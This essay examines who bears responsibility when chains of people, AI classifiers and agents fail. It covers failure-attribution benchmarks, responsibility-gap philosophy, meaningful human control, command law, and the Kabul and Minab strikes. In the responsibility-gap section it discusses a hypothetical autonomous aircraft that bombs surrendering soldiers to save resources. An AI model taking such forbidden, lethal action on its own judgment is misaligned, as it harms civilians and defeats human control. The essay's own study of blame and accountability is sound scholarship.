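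The students also seem to have distinguished contributing from being responsible. With the accurate system, those with low ability rated their own contribution at 2.5 out of 7 but gave 4.3 to the statement that a human using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". The statements differ in wording, so the comparison is rough.

### Finding the faulty step automatically

Both measures require someone to know which links failed. In a run by several AI agents, finding out can mean reading hundreds of messages, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Their programs need a record of each step. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes tracing the actual cause of an outcome through a chain of delegations as a largely open problem.

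The 2025 Who&When benchmark tests whether a program can name the agent and the step responsible for a failure. It contains 184 failed runs in which annotators marked the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark's three methods with newer language models. Models given the whole record at once identified the exact step in only 15–18% of runs. Repeatedly halving the record to narrow down the error raised this to 32–38%.

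DeFA first works out which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces how an error could have spread. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked a film when comparing two lists, and the final answer was five films instead of six. The wrong answer appeared at step 19, but DeFA traced it to the comparison at step 16, as the annotators had. With the best-performing model, DeFA named the right agent in 72.3% of the runs and the exact step in 52.7%.

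Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers replay a successful run up to some point, insert an error, and keep the result only if the run then fails (*ReCast*, 2026). They therefore know which step caused the failure without relying on annotators. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text runs from this benchmark. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 90.86% of all 6,257 text runs, using a simple program that ranks steps by the words and character sequences in them. On TraceElephant, a set of 218 naturally occurring failures, the same method found the exact step only 27.06% of the time, though it still did better than the other methods tested.

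Part of this drop arises because the TraceElephant runs have about 27 steps to choose from on average, compared with about six in *Who&When Pro*, and because there were far fewer natural failures to learn from. However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that inserting an error can also leave clues to its location. In one of the eight text systems in *Who&When Pro*, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so always choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these runs scored at least as well, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Models without such training lost at most 9 points.

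For natural failures, the best of these results are correct in about a quarter to half of runs, depending on the benchmark. This is already useful for repairs, because an engineer can check a few neighbouring steps, and DeFA's best model came within three steps of the annotated error in 71.7% of the Who&When runs. But this accuracy is much too low for deciding which supplier should pay for a truck.

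The definition of a decisive error has a problem that more accurate programs would not fix, because it relies on the same test that failed for the camera and the sonar. If two mistakes were each enough to ruin a run, correcting either one alone would not make the run succeed, so neither is decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects to naming a single culprit because analysts may reasonably blame different steps. Another benchmark, AEGIS, requires the full set of faulty agents, which is harder to identify. According to *AgentSoV* (2026), when GPT-5.5 examined runs step by step, it ranked a faulty agent first in 67.9% of them but named the exact set in only 8.3%, slightly below random guessing. The paper's proposed method named the exact set in 46.8%. Even a complete list would not show how much each agent contributed.

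### Causal share and fault

None of these numbers is enough to determine who is at fault. A supplier that hid a known defect and an analyst who looked carefully but missed faint damage can both have a degree of responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern accept this and deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives. They say President Truman was undoubtedly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally requires considering what else he could have done.

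In Douer and Meyer's model, the human share can fall as a person's conduct gets worse. An analyst who approves every label without looking at it has a share of 0, because the classifier then determines every report, so a low share should not count as an excuse.

Causal measures supply only one of the facts needed to judge fault. If Porter and colleagues are right that a party can be morally responsible only for an error it caused, a degree of responsibility of 0 means that the party is not at fault, but a degree of 1 only means that its conduct needs examining.

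We can also use Douer and Meyer's model to help judge the analyst's conduct, by comparing the analyst's actual share with the share a careful analyst would have had. If a careful analyst with the same photographs and the same amount of time would have had a share of 30%, and the actual analyst's share was 0, that suggests neglect. If even a careful analyst would have had a share close to 0, the approval was a formality, and the person who made the analyst sign for the reports has more to explain than the analyst does.

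## Whether anyone is morally responsible when a chain fails

A bridge can give way under a truck even when everybody in the chain has been careful. Suppose the supplier tested its classifier thoroughly, the drone firm had good reasons to choose it, and the analyst looked closely at the photographs before approving the classifier's false label. The supplier could not have predicted this particular mistake, because nobody wrote the classifier's rule for telling sound bridges from damaged ones; the classifier derived it from examples. Some philosophers think nobody is to blame for the driver's injuries in such a case.

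### The responsibility-gap argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people usually assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and otherwise the manufacturer is. For example, people who burn down their house with an ordinary candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This custom works because operators know from a manual, or from common knowledge in the case of a candle, how the product should behave, and so they can control it.

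Matthias argues that the usual way of assigning responsibility breaks down when machines learn. One example is a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a tall building leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Such a system learns by trial and error, so its makers have to allow some errors.

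Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft, and the aircraft itself, and finds each option unsatisfactory.

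Together the two papers suggest this argument:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The designers of a learning system can neither control nor foresee what it will do in a particular situation.
3. The operators and commanders who use it cannot do so either.
4. The system itself is not a fitting target of blame.
5. Some of the harms it causes nevertheless call for blame.
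6. Therefore, some harms call for blame that no one fittingly bears.

Matthias thinks that modern societies cannot do without learning machines, so morality and law will have to adapt. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because respect for enemies requires that someone bear responsibility for the decision to kill them. Sparrow adds that having a human approve each attack may not help if that person has seconds to decide and relies on a program to tell friend from foe. The argument therefore applies well beyond robots, since almost everyone in a long chain relies on outputs they cannot check.

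### What designers and commanders can foresee

The supplier can foresee that its classifier will misread some photographs, and can measure how often, even though it cannot foresee which ones or when. Matthias anticipates this reply and rejects it, arguing that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, errors can still occur, and the statistic does not determine who is responsible for one.

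That is true of the single error, but people do control whether they sell or use a system, and statistics give them the information they need to do so responsibly. If the supplier knew that its classifier was wrong about a quarter of the time during floods and still sold it for flood surveys, it would deserve blame for the sale, whichever bridge the classifier got wrong. Matthias partly agrees, accepting that a lift manufacturer that failed to advertise the dangers might be responsible for selling the lifts, but doubts that a safer alternative would always exist.

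Sparrow has a separate reason for excusing commanders. A commander who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land off target and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks an unpredictable robot differs from a stray shell because it chooses its target. Such a robot is more like a child soldier, who can make decisions but is not mature enough to bear the blame for them. The officer who sends a child into battle does not control what the child does, so Sparrow sees a difficulty in blaming the officer for it.

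The comparison with child soldiers seems to support the opposite conclusion. Few people would accept an officer's excuse that the children were out of control, because sending them to kill without being able to control them is a large part of what the officer did wrong. A commander who releases an unpredictable weapon among civilians is at fault for much the same reason.

Some failures cannot be blamed on the decision to deploy. If the classifier makes far fewer mistakes than human inspectors, and everyone has tested it and respected its limits, using it was reasonable, but it may still fail in a way that nobody had cause to expect. The machine is no better a candidate for blame. Sparrow argues that a machine can be blamed only if it can be punished, and that damaging a robot or docking its wages would punish it only if it could suffer in a way that moved us. But a robot like that would be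 a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put a moral person in danger.

### Whether every harm calls for blame

Once the people are excused and the machine is ruled out, the argument for a responsibility gap depends on the claim that the harm calls for blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that this claim can never be true when there is nobody to blame. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to attribute it to someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. They conclude that the notion of a responsibility gap is incoherent.

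This argument depends on a strict reading of "fitting". Someone who defends the idea of a responsibility gap can instead say that somebody usually deserves blame for this kind of harm, but that this time nobody does. That view is coherent, and it probably describes what troubles most people about such cases.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why people see responsibility gaps where there are none. One reason is that people move too quickly from a bad outcome to blame, without considering whether those involved had an excuse. Another is that people look only at whoever was closest to the harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash but is to blame for getting into the car. Someone else can also be indirectly to blame, as when a self-driving car crashes because its engineers were negligent.

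Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to comparing machines with human adults, as Sparrow does when he observes that a human who had bombed the surrendering soldiers would immediately face a war crimes charge. They reply that a system without moral agency is more like a young child, who can do harm without anyone being to blame. After such harm we usually look for a negligent adult, but sometimes there is none. In the case of the careful supplier, firm and analyst, the collapse seems to have been an accident for which nobody is to blame, though the driver may still be owed compensation.

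In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that the real problem is unacceptable risk. Their later paper defines a *control gap* as the difference between the control an agent has and the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A classifier lacks this ability, but its makers can build it to behave as if it had it, for example by having it mark a bridge "unclear" when muddy water hides the supports. If it marks the bridge "intact" instead, and so exposes drivers to an unacceptable risk, it has a control gap even if the bridge doesn't collapse.

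The people who build, sell and regulate such systems have a duty to close these gaps. Giving them this duty is better than waiting for an accident and then looking for someone to blame. But they share the duty, and each may expect the others to fulfil it.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Someone could also volunteer in advance to take responsibility for whatever a chain of systems does. Champagne and Tonkens propose this for autonomous weapons in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, where a person of sufficiently high standing accepts "blank check" responsibility. But agreeing to bear blame does not make a person blameworthy, any more than volunteering to serve someone else's prison sentence makes a person guilty.

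In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener rejects their proposal and defends a weaker one. Kiener argues that people cannot make themselves blameworthy just by saying so, but they can make themselves answerable, before or after the harm. The blameless head of the drone firm could promise to explain the collapse to the driver, apologise for it and see that the firm learned from it. The driver would then have somebody to turn to, and nobody would have to pretend that the head of the firm had done wrong.

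The value of taking responsibility depends on what the person does next. Someone who then refuses to answer questions has given the driver very little. Someone also has to come forward, which is easier to arrange before a survey than after a truck has gone into the river.

### Old gaps and welcome gaps

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that machines create a new problem. Tigard regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of technology. Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), challenges those who worry about gaps to specify more clearly when they occur and to explain why they would be bad. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces the disagreement to older disputes about reactive attitudes, the feelings such as resentment and gratitude with which people respond to each other's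 conduct.

Blameless harm is not new. A dog that has never shown aggression may bite a visitor through no fault of its owner. Learning machines could still make such harm more common by taking over work that people could deserve blame for doing badly. Whether this is a loss depends on whether the machines also cause less harm than people did.

John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something of great moral importance, and the person who chooses may carry the guilt for years. If the relief agency has one load of medicine and two villages that need it, leaving the choice to a machine could spare an official that guilt.

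But somebody still has to choose the machine and the criteria it applies. An agency that tells it to favour the larger village has made the tragic choice itself, and one that lets it use criteria nobody has examined is reckless. Relieving the official may also harm the people who go without medicine. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims can make sense of what has happened to them when there is a responsibility gap. Danaher's argument is most convincing where every option is tragic and the people affected have accepted the procedure beforehand.

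### The problem of many hands

The problem of many hands can arise even when people control every act, whereas in the responsibility-gap argument, nobody sufficiently controls the act that causes the harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to government decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the results. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) applied the idea to software, which is also the work of many people, and described other obstacles to accountability, including the habit of blaming the computer.

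The bridge survey could fail in this way even if the classifier behaved predictably. Suppose the supplier printed its warning about muddy water on page 40 of the manual. The firm asked its language-model agent for a one-sentence summary. The analyst, near the end of a shift, spent slightly less time on each photograph than the contract required. The commander did not ask which parts of the bridge the drone had seen. None of these lapses is grave, but together they cause a truck to fall into the river.

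Outsiders may be unable to discover who did what. Even with a complete record, the blame may seem too small for the loss. Having more people involved does not make each one less to blame. An analyst's haste, for example, is no more excusable if a commander was careless too.

Four minor faults can combine to cause a serious loss without making anyone guilty of a major fault. How much blame people deserve depends on what they did and what they could foresee, so the total blame can seem too small for the loss. That is uncomfortable, but it would be unjust to exaggerate anyone's fault to match the size of the loss.

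Thompson holds individuals responsible for their own contributions, instead of taking the usual approaches of putting all the responsibility on the person at the top or spreading it over the whole organisation. These contributions can include failing to repair a faulty arrangement. If a manager at the firm knew that every check in the survey had become lax and did nothing, that manager's fault is greater than any of the four lapses.

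### Groups that are responsible when no member is

An organisation can also reach a decision that all its members think is wrong. Suppose a panel of three engineers must decide whether to open a bridge. Under its rules, the panel votes separately on the deck, the supports and the approach road, and opens the bridge if each part is judged sound by a majority.

| Engineer | Deck sound? | Supports sound? | Approach road sound? | Would open the bridge alone? |
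|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Panel** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Opens it** |

A panel of three engineers might vote separately on whether each part of a bridge is safe, and open the bridge if every part passes. If each engineer thinks a different part is unsafe, every part passes by two votes to one, and the panel opens a bridge that all three would have kept closed. If the bridge then collapses, each engineer can say that they voted honestly and followed the rules. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses cases with this structure to argue that groups can be agents in their own right.

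As Veluwenkamp and Hindriks recount, the philosopher David Copp argues that the group must be blameworthy in such cases, because all the members have excuses and it is implausible that nobody is to blame. But this assumes that somebody is to blame, which is the point in dispute. If nobody was at fault, there may be no blame for the group to bear. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that a group can lack moral agency too, for instance if it responds only to its own advantage.

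Groups can be morally responsible, however, if they can take in warnings, weigh moral reasons and change what they do. The panel could have discussed the fact that all three members wanted the bridge closed, and adopted a better rule. If it had ignored earlier complaints about the rule, it would be reasonable to blame the panel. Anyone who blames a group should still look for people who could have changed it. Some of the engineers could have objected before the bridge opened, so it would probably be reasonable to blame them too.

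The same reasoning applies to the drone firm or the army, but not to the whole chain. The agency, the army, the firm and the supplier have no common procedure for considering a warning or deciding what to do about it, so holding them responsible as a group would mean blaming something that cannot act.

### The Kabul strike of 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. The strike killed Zemerai Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The military had mistaken Ahmadi for an attacker who threatened the airport, where a bombing three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans.

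Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) says that Said found no violation of the law and concluded that the people involved had sincerely believed the car was an imminent threat. It attributes the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes Said calling it "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved".

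Other accounts describe what some of those involved did. Geographical Imaginations (2023) describes up to six drones following the car for eight hours. It adds that the commander of a strike cell in Qatar had delegated authority for air strikes, but the ground force commander gave final approval for this one. Roque, in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, reports that the strike cell wrongly identified Ahmadi as a potential threat. Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike* cites an internal inquiry that found analysts had mistaken a package in the car for explosives. The investigators later found evidence that a child was at the site two minutes before the launch. Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes Said explaining that the investigators had weeks to study the data,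 while the strike team had hours.

| Party | Contribution | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Drone crews | Followed the car and supplied video | Others decided what the video meant |
| Analysts | Misjudged the package | Little time, and warnings of an imminent attack |
| Strike cell | Identified Ahmadi as a threat | The same pressure, and a sincere belief |
| Ground force commander | Approved the strike | Relied on the strike cell's assessment |
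| Those in charge of procedures | Left weak safeguards against confirmation bias and missed civilians | No time pressure, but perhaps no clear warning |

The last row is an inference from Said's recommendations, which included new procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike and a review of how teams check for civilians.

Nobody was punished for the US strike that killed Afghan civilians. Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin asked Generals Frank McKenzie and Richard Clarke for recommendations, and neither proposed any discipline. OPB's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021) reports that Austin endorsed their decisions.

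The strike looks more like the result of many small faults than an example of the gap Matthias described. The Defense Department's summary attributes it to people's interpretation of the intelligence and the car's movements, and mentions no learning system that acted unpredictably. A finding that nobody was criminally negligent does not rule out lesser faults, such as failing to look for an innocent explanation of a driver's movements over eight hours. The Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, went further and denied that negligence, misconduct or poor leadership had caused the strike, Coffee or Die reported.

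The denial of poor leadership is harder to accept than the sympathy for people who had to decide quickly, because Said's recommendations concern weaknesses that existed before that day. In Uruzgan in 2010, people had also interpreted ambiguous video in the light of a threat they already feared, and had disagreed about whether children were present. The armed forces therefore had some warning, even if nobody in the Qatar strike cell remembered it. Amnesty International USA's *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) also pointed to long-standing problems that military leaders had not addressed. An organisation that learns of a weakness and doesn't fix it can be at fault even if each member of a later team has a good excuse.

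There are also signs of a failure to enforce. McKenzie led Central Command, which was responsible for the operation. In September he said, "I am fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome", according to Coffee or Die. Three months later, he was one of the two generals recommending whether anyone should face consequences. In Bovens's terms, part of the forum came from the chain of command it was supposed to judge. To take responsibility in the way Kiener defends, McKenzie would have had to answer to somebody, preferably including the Ahmadi family.

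A separate question is whether officials are responsible for what they said after the strike. Truthout reports that within three hours analysts had assessed that at least three children were dead, while officials were still saying they had no indications of civilian deaths. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called the strike "righteous" three days after it happened. The Defense Department maintains that its early statements reflected what people sincerely believed. That may be true if the analysts' assessment had not reached the speakers, but the threat to the airport could not excuse repeating a claim without checking it.

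The available evidence therefore suggests both many small faults and weak enforcement, with the most serious questions about the people who controlled the procedures. It cannot settle how much blame any individual deserves, because the full report is classified. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* treats a lack of public accountability as separate from a lack of culpability. In Kabul, for example, people may have been culpable, but the public cannot tell who they were or whether their superiors judged them fairly.

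### Meaningful human control

In Kabul, many humans controlled individual steps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to specify what else is needed. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is present but controls little, while a commander may keep control of a weapon without approving each shot, by understanding the weapon and using it only where it will behave as intended. The paper sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

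The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. In their example, a program learns to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It gives the right answers until it is given a photograph of a husky in the snow. A bridge classifier that had learned to detect debris could fail in the same way on a bridge whose debris had washed away. The analysts in Kabul made a comparable mistake if they treated careful handling of a package as evidence of explosives, since people also handle fragile things carefully.

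Designers can satisfy the tracking condition by improving the system or by simplifying its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot safely deal with cyclists. The drone firm could likewise choose not to use its classifier over muddy water.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what the system can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame them, or otherwise hold them to account, for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap when programmers know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to answer for its use, and the commanders accept that role but overestimate the weapon. In that case, nobody satisfies the tracing condition.

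A long chain makes this easier to miss, because the knowledge can be spread among more people. The bridge survey might look like this:

| Person | What they understand | Who they think will answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's designer | Labels are unreliable over muddy water | The drone firm |
| Drone pilot | The photographs show only the deck | The commander |
| Engineer who set up the language-model agent | Short summaries can leave out warnings | Whoever reads the summary |
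| Commander | Wrongly believes that the report covers the whole bridge | The commander |

The commander accepts responsibility but does not know the limits of the survey. The other three each know a limit but expect somebody else to answer for the result. Naming the commander as the responsible officer would not satisfy the tracing condition, because the commander would still not know the limits. The firm could satisfy it by giving one person the job of releasing reports, telling that person about all three limits, and making clear that drivers will rely on each report.

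That person would still have to rely on others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who must check an aircraft's systems before flying but cannot repeat the work of every engineer and mechanic. If the pilot checks properly and an accident happens because an engineer did not, responsibility traces back to the engineer. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible. A supplier that refuses to disclose how its classifier performs in floods prevents the firm from finding out whether the classifier is suitable.

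The condition needs two additions to be useful for a long chain. It has to apply to the chain as a whole, because otherwise a separate expert for each component could satisfy it while nobody understood how the components worked together. The person who satisfies it also needs the power to act. A junior analyst could know every limit of the survey and expect to be blamed if the bridge collapsed, yet have no way to keep the truck off it.

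## Commanders who act on automated information

Unlike a junior analyst, a commander can usually decide whether a convoy or a strike goes ahead, because it needs an order. But the commander may know the target only as an entry on a screen, put there by people and programs several links away. If the order kills the wrong people, lawyers can ask whether the commander committed a crime by giving it, whether the commander failed to control subordinates who committed one, and whether the state broke its obligations. These questions can have different answers even for a single strike.

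### Orders, subordinates and states

Suppose a targeting program lists a clinic as an ammunition store. A commander orders a strike on it, and patients die.

If the commander knew that the building was a clinic, giving the order was a war crime, even though a program had labelled the building a target. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects, and it covers people who order the crime as well as those who carry it out.

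Now suppose the commander did not know, but a targeting officer did, and left the clinic on the list to keep the numbers up. The officer may have committed a crime. Whether the commander is guilty too depends on command responsibility. For military commanders, Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets three main elements:

1. The commander had effective command and control over the forces that committed the crime.
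2. The commander knew or, in the circumstances, should have known that they were committing it or about to commit it.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crime, or to refer it to the authorities for investigation.

The crime must also have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. If the commander had ignored complaints from other staff that this officer was keeping protected buildings on the list, a court could convict the commander without proof that the commander wanted to destroy a clinic.

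Or perhaps nobody lied, and the army never updated its records after the clinic opened. Then there may be no criminal, but the state is still responsible. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, makes each side responsible for all acts of people in its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The patients' families would have to show that the state broke a rule, but not which officer was at fault. If the army had checked as carefully as it could and was still wrong, many governments would argue that it broke no rule and that any payment would be voluntary.

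Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recalls that American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map. The United States later paid China and the victims' families. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others, but nobody stood trial. Whether a state should compensate victims is a separate question from whether any individual committed a crime.

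### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Suppose a machine-learning program, not a person, inferred the false entry from pictures, and the commander had heard that the program often mistook buildings where trucks unload for ammunition stores. There is a case for treating the program as the commander's subordinate. A commander can give it tasks, limit where it works, monitor it and switch it off, which is more control than most officers have over a platoon. Command responsibility exists to make people with that kind of power use it. If the doctrine covered only soldiers, an army could shield its commanders by replacing soldiers with machines.

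The wording of Article 28 counts against treating an automated system as a commander's subordinate. It applies to forces that commit crimes, and most crimes in the Rome Statute require intent and knowledge. The court can try only human beings. The part of the third element that concerns referring crimes for prosecution also becomes meaningless, since a classifier cannot be prosecuted. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* similarly states that the rules on attacks impose obligations on people, not on the weapons they use.

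A defender of the idea could drop the requirement of a crime and ask whether the program did something that would have been a crime if a soldier had done it knowingly. But this would change the doctrine more than it seems to. A commander convicted under Article 28 is held responsible in connection with a crime someone else committed. If there was no crime, only a bad inference by the program, the commander would become a war criminal for supervising equipment badly. Poor supervision may deserve punishment, but probably as a different offense.

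So the objections are correct about the present law. But a commander can still be responsible, because the people who run the program are subordinates in the ordinary sense. An operator who keeps using it after realising that it cannot tell clinics from ammunition stores may be committing a crime, and a commander who learns of this has to step in. The difficulty remains when neither has a guilty mind. For such cases, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would have to pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual was criminally responsible. This seems better than stretching the word "subordinate" to cover software, because it allows compensation without a culprit, although it doesn't punish anyone.

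### What a commander should have known

Just Security describes Article 28 as requiring that a commander knew of a violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. That is close to the statute's test for civilian superiors, such as ministers. Military commanders face a stricter "should have known" test, which can apply to a commander who never received the information but should have sought it. Both tests concern knowledge of crimes by subordinates. How much a commander should have known about an automated system matters mainly in judging whether the commander took proper precautions and whether a mistake was reasonable.

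One argument for demanding a lot of commanders is that programs come with test results, which show how often they are wrong. A commander who approves a list of 1,000 targets, knowing that about 2% of such entries are wrong, should expect about 20 errors, even without knowing which entries are wrong.

One defence of commanders is that they lack the training to examine a model and the time to repeat the tests. They rely on the people who bought the system, tested it and reviewed its legality, and may have no reason to suspect that the test results do not hold in the war they are fighting.

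Both sides have a point, but about different duties. A commander does not need to know how the program works, but can reasonably be expected to know what its output is based on, how old that information is, when the program tends to fail and which checks it does not perform. A good commander would ask a human intelligence officer much the same things. Although the expected 20 errors do not prove that the commander should have known about the clinic, they give the commander a reason to arrange a further check, especially for buildings where a mistake could kill many civilians.

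### The duty to verify and the excuse of mistake

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must also take constant care to spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If there is doubt about whether a building such as a school is in military use, Article 52 requires them to presume that it is not. The United States has not joined the protocol, but according to Just Security, lawyers widely regard these rules as customary law that binds every state.

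What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A unit under fire may have to act on a single radio message, but planners who have had weeks to prepare a strike on a building can reasonably be expected to look at a recent picture of it.

Automation makes it easy to mistake repeated information for independent confirmation. If a program copies the label "ammunition store" from a database and shows it on a map next to a confidence score, an officer who checks both the map and the database has consulted only one source. To verify the target, the officer would need evidence that could have contradicted the database, such as a new image or the judgment of an analyst who had not seen the label.

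A commander's mistake is not necessarily a crime. Late in 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered troops retreating through northern Norway to evacuate the population and destroy the buildings, because he feared that Soviet forces were close behind. The Soviets did not follow in strength. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted Rendulic on this charge, though it convicted him of other crimes. The judges reasoned that, given how conditions appeared at the time, he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was urgently necessary. Under what lawyers now call the Rendulic rule, a court judges a commander's decision on the information available when it was made.

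When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that commanders must base their decisions on information from all sources "reasonably available" to them. A commander who had only a false label has a strong excuse if nobody could have known better, but a weak one if photographs were available and nobody looked at them.

The honesty of a mistake and its reasonableness also matter at different points:

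| The commander's state of mind | Duty to verify | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly and reasonably took the clinic for an ammunition store | Met | No |
| Honestly thought so, but carelessly skipped an easy check | Broken | Usually not |
| Saw a serious risk that it was a clinic, and went ahead | Broken | Disputed |
| Knew that it was a clinic | Broken | Yes |

The dispute over recklessness, in the third row, comes from differences between courts. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, which most lawyers read as excluding recklessness. The same attack can therefore be a war crime under the tribunal's case law but not under the Rome Statute.

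### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during classes. Just Security describes three impacts on the compound, while later accounts mention two missiles. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents, and the second hit that room.

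Counts of the dead differ. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final figure as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives Iranian state media's figure of 168. In March, Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. Later counts are mostly lower, as often happens once investigators have names instead of estimates.

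Much of what is known about how the school became a target comes from officials who spoke anonymously. In March, the New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary conclusions of the military's inquiry. Several accounts from September onwards rely on a Bloomberg investigation, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a strongly partisan newsletter, summarises that investigation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits the Los Angeles Times with a more detailed account of the databases, but the Los Angeles Times article also appears to be Bloomberg's, since Bloomberg had contacted the intelligence agency for comment. These accounts should therefore not count as three independent confirmations.

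The school had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained three public entrances. Bright paint and a sports field made its new use visible in satellite images. Anyone could compare the images, so these facts do not depend on anonymous sources.

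In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. According to The Decoder, the tool was not connected to the official target database, so the analyst's note never reached the commanders. This is the clearest case of a faulty handover in the chain.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the building as part of the base. The Decoder describes the main database, MIDB, as a product of the 1980s that relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies. People reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. One possible reason, according to The New York Times, is that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the agency, which concentrated on missiles and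 on countries such as China.

The New York Times found that officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, used the old data to create coordinates for the strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) and Just Security both repeat this finding. It fits a UN fact-finding mission's conclusion, reported by the Associated Press, that the school building was the missile's intended point of impact.

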